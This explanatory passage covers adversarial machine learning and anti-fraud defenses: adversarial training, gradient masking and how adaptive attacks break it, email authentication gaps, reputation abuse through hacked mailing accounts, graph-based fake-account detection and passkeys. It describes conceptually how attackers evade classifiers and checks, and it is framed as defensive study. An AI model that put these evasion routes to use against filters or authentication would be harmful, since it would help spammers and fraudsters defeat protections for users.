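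Evasion was harder when a larger share of the original email's words were features. In the researchers' statistical model, a ten-percentage-point increase in this share roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. This supports using many features, though the experiment had only ten original emails, which could have differed in other ways.

Ke and colleagues also tried randomly reversing 10 percent of the filter's decisions. The workers' average score fell from 26.9 to 20.3, mainly because misleading feedback made it harder for them to learn what the filter reacted to. No mail provider could use this defense at that rate, because it would junk about one in ten wanted emails that the filter would otherwise deliver.

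### Adversarial training

For images, developers can't list the features to group or protect, so they train on attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for the rule with the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example:

minimize over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

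Here θ is the network's weights, Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, and ℓ is the loss. This is a min-max problem because the attacker maximizes the quantity that the developer minimizes. In practice, for each batch of images, a gradient attack finds harmful changes with the weights fixed, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. With a ten-step attack, training takes about eleven times as much computation, since each step takes about as much as an ordinary update.

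The spam filter with features A and B illustrates the result. Suppose the attacker can reword spam freely but can't change the linked site's age and traffic. During training, the attacker always sets B, the wording, to whichever value lowers the spam score. Any weight on B, positive or negative, then makes spam look more like wanted mail, so the best weight is zero. The resulting filter relies only on A and is right 80 percent of the time with or without an attack, whereas the ordinary filter's accuracy falls from 90 to 45 percent under attack.

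Image networks show the same trade-off. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary images and raised it far more under attack. Larger networks and more training images improve both kinds of accuracy. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 74 percent under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They estimated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent, partly because some permitted changes alter a small picture so much that people misclassify it too.

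Adversarial training protects only against the changes in Δ(x). A network that withstands shifts of 8/255 per pixel may still fail if someone rotates the image or puts on printed glasses. Adversarial training also ignores how much effort or money a permitted change takes, whereas the methods of Dalvi and Björkegren weigh this against the gain. It is therefore easier to apply when nobody knows how hard each change is to make, but it may give up useful features that few attackers would bother to forge.

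### Testing a defense against attackers who know it

Attackers can adapt to a classifier after it is trained, so a test that reuses old attacks doesn't measure how well it will resist new ones. Tong and colleagues trained one detector on the output of EvadeML, a program that alters real PDF files, and then attacked it with other programs. The detector was quite fragile, even though it had been trained on working malicious files, because it had learned to resist only the kinds of changes EvadeML makes.

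A defense can also make standard attacks fail without removing the weakness they exploit. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a standard gradient attack can't use it to choose which changes to make. The classifier looks robust, but images that fool it still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by working out the changes on a substitute model. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defenses and found that seven relied on similar interference with the gradient. With attacks adapted to each defense, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

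Some flaws in a robustness test are easy to spot. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different picture, so accuracy should fall to zero as the allowed change grows. If it doesn't, the attack program is probably not working properly. Similarly, a white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one, because the white-box attacker has the same information and more.

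The Kenyan experiment tested its rules against people who could read the weights and calculate their earnings, but who had only a week for each challenge and at most about $10 to gain. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report about a more determined opponent, who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's approvals, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day.

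## Using evidence that costs more to fake

Better training can help a classifier make fuller use of its input, but it can't add information. If a spammer can change every feature a filter uses for a few cents, no choice of weights will keep the spam out for long. The alternative is to collect evidence that is harder to fake, such as proof that a login comes from the owner's phone.

### Costly signals

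Economists call such evidence a costly signal. It separates honest from dishonest senders when

cost to an honest sender < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest sender

The economist Michael Spence described this condition in 1973, using education as his example. In the hiring example above, education cost talented applicants $5 and untalented ones $12, and the job paid $10, so only the talented ones had reason to get it. The cost has to differ between the two groups, not just be high. If education cost everyone $8, everyone would get it, and if it cost everyone $12, nobody would.

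### What the email standards prove

The sender's software fills in the "From" line of an email, so anyone can write a bank's address there unless something else checks it. Three standards let the owner of a domain name make such forgery harder.

| Standard | What it checks | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Whether the sending server is on a list published by the domain in the return address | That domain lets this server send its mail | Whether the "From" line is true |
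| DKIM | A digital signature, using a public key that the signing domain publishes | Someone with that domain's private key signed the message, and the signed parts haven't changed since | Whether the signing domain is the one the reader sees |
| DMARC | Whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the "From" line | The owner of the visible domain authorized its use | Whether the message is honest or wanted |

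Suppose the owner of cheap-loans.example sends an email that claims to come from bank.example. He can publish an SPF list for his own domain and sign the message with his own key, so the message passes both SPF and DKIM. *Forward Pass* explains that DKIM allows this because it doesn't compare the signing domain with the domain in the "From" line. DMARC does compare them, so the message fails. But if he registers bank-loans.example and uses it in the "From" line, the message can pass all three checks.

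Herr and Levine's *RFC 9989*, the current DMARC standard, states that a pass implies nothing about the value of a message and that the standard doesn't address lookalike domains or false display names. DMARC also doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so it can't show which person at a company wrote the message. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published the standard in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

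*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 800,000 phishing emails and 4 billion others that reached employees of thousands of organizations during three months of 2020 and 2021. In January 2020, 30.0 percent of the clean emails passed DMARC, compared with 10.4 percent of the phishing emails. A pass was therefore useful but far from decisive evidence that a message was clean, multiplying the odds by about 2.9.

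### Sender and link reputation

Authentication is more useful when combined with reputation, a record of how much wanted and unwanted mail a sender has sent. Without authentication, a spammer could benefit from a bank's good reputation by writing the bank's address in the "From" line. Herr and Levine point out that a mail provider can attribute messages that pass DMARC to the visible domain when judging that domain's reputation.

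A good reputation costs a spammer more per message than it costs an honest sender, because the spammer soon loses it. Suppose building one for a new domain takes $300 worth of work. A shop that sends a million newsletters pays 0.03 cents per message. A spammer whose domain ends up on a blocklist after 20,000 messages pays 1.5 cents per message. At Graham's upper estimate of 15 responses per million, 20,000 messages bring in 0.3 responses, so each response costs $1,000.

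Filters also keep records of the domains that messages link to, but a spammer can link to a hacked website with a clean record. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which attackers increasingly did so.

### Effects of the bulk-sender rules

Large mailbox providers have made authentication compulsory for bulk mail. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks these rules. Yahoo introduced similar rules in 2024, and DMARC Report says Microsoft's consumer mail services followed in May 2025.

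Senders responded, and Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 percent. These are Google's figures, as reported in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. If the count and the percentage cover the same period, about 143 billion such messages still arrived.

According to EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), also from a vendor, the share of the top 1.8 million domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1 percent in 2023 to 52.1 percent in early 2026. The owners of only 22.9 percent asked providers to reject or quarantine mail that fails the check. The owners of the other domains with a record asked for no action, so an impostor using those domains' names may still get through.

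None of these figures measures spam, since the count of unauthenticated mail falls as much when a spammer starts authenticating messages as when one gives up. Gmail users did report 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Google credited new AI models, according to BGR's *Gmail Is Using New AI Models To Keep Spam And Scams Out* (2024).

### Borrowing a good reputation

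Spammers can meet the new requirements too. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reports that 62 percent of the 17.8 million phishing emails analyzed by the security company Darktrace passed DMARC. At that rate, even if every honest message passed, a pass would multiply the odds that a message is honest by only 1/0.62, or about 1.6. The rate may differ in other collections of phishing emails.

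A spammer can rent access to a network that already has a good reputation. Luo and colleagues found that over a third of the phishing in their data came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. An email provider can't block these networks without also blocking a lot of wanted mail. Other attackers used networks that sent mostly phishing, but these changed from month to month, so a fixed blocklist soon went out of date. A detector that continually updated its record of each network found 3 to 5 percent more attacks than the existing classifiers at Barracuda, which took part in the study.

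Mailing services have the same problem. The business-loan campaign that Microsoft described used a reputable marketing platform, which replaced the senders' links with links to its own tracking domains. Krebs on Security reported in 2020 that criminals were sending spam through hacked customer accounts at SendGrid, another mailing service. *Phishing in the Cloud* (Tulachan, 2025) describes a newer phishing campaign that relied on SendGrid's good reputation.

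Authentication can't detect a stolen account, because the mail really comes through an authorized server. VPNCentral's *Attackers abuse Amazon SES to send phishing emails that pass security checks* makes this point about Amazon's mailing service, which criminals used to send fake invoices. A good reputation costs a spammer only as much as the cheapest way to build, rent or steal one. If a hacked account costs $10 and delivers 20,000 messages, the spammer in the example above pays $33 per response instead of $1,000.

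### Judging accounts by their neighbors

Social networks can use evidence that is harder to fake in bulk. Someone who opens a fake account chooses its photo, its stated age and the number of friend requests it sends, but doesn't control how many requests its friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Facebook that uses this difference. For each account, the system collects features of the people, groups, devices and network addresses linked to the account, and of whatever those are linked to in turn. It summarizes these features in more than 20,000 numbers, such as the average age of the friends' accounts.

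The engineers left out the account's own features. In an experimental spam model that included them, the strongest feature was whether a user had posted a link, and the model flagged almost everyone who had. Spammers could also have evaded the model by putting the link in a photo.

A neural network was first trained on more than 30 million rough labels, many from automatic rules and user reports. Its output was then used to train a second model on 240,000 more reliable labels from human reviewers.

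To see why these features are harder to alter, suppose real accounts are eight years old on average and a spammer's accounts are all new. A fake account has 50 friends, all of them also fake, so the average age of its friends' accounts is zero. To raise that average to four years, the spammer has to replace 25 of the friends with real users. If one stranger in ten accepts a request, that takes 250 requests, and the 225 that fail can also reveal that the account is fake.

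Facebook estimated the system's effect over a month by having people review 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day. Abusive accounts made up 3.8 percent of the total. Adding back the accounts that only this system had caught raises the estimate to 5.2 percent, so the system reduced abusive accounts by about 27 percent. At least 97 percent of the accounts it flagged were abusive.

Attackers had adapted to some earlier detectors within hours, but Xu and colleagues say Facebook had no reports of them adapting to this one, which had run for more than two years. This evidence is unusually good because it involves real attackers. However, the estimate comes from Facebook and assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way without the system. In *SocialWatch*, Huang, Xie and colleagues also describe social-graph features as hard to mimic, based on an earlier system for detecting attackers'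 accounts.

The method has less evidence about accounts with few connections. An attacker could also try to get an innocent person flagged by befriending them from many abusive accounts. Xu and colleagues think this would be difficult because the victim would have to accept several friend requests, and Facebook lets people it has flagged ask for a human review.

### A key in the phone

A service that checks faces over the internet has to decide from the images it receives, so anyone with suitable images can try from anywhere. A key stored in the phone changes what the service has to check. When the owner registers, the phone creates a private key, which stays in protected hardware, and a matching public key, which it sends to the service. A login then takes four steps:

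1. The service sends the phone a new random number.
2. The phone checks the owner's face.
3. If the face matches, the phone signs the number with the private key.
4. The service verifies the signature with the public key.

The face only unlocks the private key and is never sent to the service. Unless the cryptography is broken, nobody can produce the signature without that key, and a recorded signature is useless because the next login uses a different number.

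Suppose a fake face gets past a check once in 100 attempts. If a service accepts faces over the internet, an attacker with photos of 100,000 customers can expect to get into about 1,000 accounts by trying each one once. If the service also requires a key stored on the customer's phone, the attacker has to steal a phone for every account, even though the fake faces work as well as before.

Passkeys use this method to replace passwords. Each passkey belongs to one website's domain, and the browser won't use it on another. If a phishing email leads someone to an imitation of their bank's website, they have no password to type in, and the browser won't offer the bank's passkey. Companies such as Apple and Google can copy encrypted passkeys to the owner's other devices. This helps when a phone breaks, but it gives attackers a reason to target the account used for the copying.

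### What signed camera output would add

A device key doesn't help when a service needs an image of someone's face, as when a bank compares a new customer with the photo on an identity card. In that case, the camera could have its own key and sign each image together with a random number from the bank. An attacker who injected a video in place of the camera's output would have no valid signature for it. According to Apple's security documentation, the iPhone uses a version of this internally, with its face camera signing images and depth maps before sending them to the hardware that does the matching.

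A signature shows which camera produced an image, but a camera will also sign an image of a mask, so the bank still needs a liveness check. Cropping or compressing a signed image invalidates the signature unless trusted hardware signs the result again. The camera's software can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for signed photographs from one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image containing material from an unsigned file.

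### Stolen phones, account recovery and first enrollment

Most phones accept a passcode when the face check fails, so a thief who has watched the owner type it may not need a fake face. In 2024 Apple added an option that requires Face ID or a fingerprint, with no passcode alternative, for some sensitive actions away from familiar places. This stops the thief from using the passcode for those actions, but it makes their security depend more on the face check.

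People lose their phones, so services need another way to let them in. An attacker can use it too, by posing as an owner who has lost a phone. If the service emails a recovery link, breaking into the account is no harder than breaking into the mailbox, however strong the passkey is. A service can instead require a second key that the owner keeps elsewhere, or wait a few days and warn the owner on every known device, though both options also make recovery harder for honest people.

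No key exists when a user first enrolls. A key can later show that the same device has returned, but not that its first user was who they claimed to be. To check that identity, a bank typically relies on an identity document and a selfie, and the selfie has all the weaknesses of remote face checks. The chip in a modern passport makes the document stronger evidence, because it contains a photo that the issuing government has signed. The bank still has to establish that the person at the camera is the one in the photo.

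### What honest people pay

Honest senders sometimes fail these checks too. When a university forwards a bank's email to a former student, SPF usually fails because the university's server isn't on the bank's list. Mailing lists can break both SPF and DKIM. Herr and Levine say that providers must not reject a message solely because the owner of the sender's domain asks them to, but they expect few providers to follow this advice. Such rejections can also get the recipient removed from a mailing list, because the list's software treats them as a sign that the address no longer works.

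Small organizations may also find the requirements harder to meet. EasyDMARC found valid records at 95 percent of Fortune 500 companies, compared with about half of the top 1.8 million domains. The US government's test of face checks allowed active systems to reject 5 percent of live users, which would be 50,000 people at a bank with a million customers.

Stronger evidence can also require more personal data. To judge one account, Facebook's system may collect hundreds of features from each of hundreds of neighbors. Its engineers removed age, gender and country to avoid penalizing groups that attackers often imitate. They found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups they compared, but warned that retraining could create some. Passkeys are better for privacy, since face data stays on the device and each website gets a different public key.

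Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the burden that a rule f places on people who deserve acceptance, those with the label y = 1:

social burden = E[ lowest cost c(x, x′) of reaching an accepted x′, given y = 1 ]

Milli and colleagues define social burden as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. They prove that this burden rises when an institution reduces its errors under gaming by tightening its rule. They assume that features which make a good outcome more likely are also more expensive to acquire.

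Suppose three creditworthy applicants have scores of 50, 60 and 70, and raising a score costs $10 per point. If the bank requires 60, the first has to spend $100 and the others nothing, for an average of $33. If it requires 70 to keep out people who inflate their scores, the average rises to $100. For a second group with the same scores but paying $15 per point, the average would rise from $50 to $150, so the gap between the groups would grow from $17 to $50.

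Groups can also start from different scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Milli and colleagues found that raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups at every cost per point they tried, though they had to assume those costs.

Their proof also assumes that two people with the same features find them equally hard to change, whether or not they deserve acceptance. A signal that is much harder to fake than to produce honestly violates this assumption. An owner can unlock their phone in a second, but an impostor has to steal it first. A bank that asks for a device key can therefore identify customers more accurately with little extra burden on most of them, though those without a suitable phone have to buy one or go to a branch.
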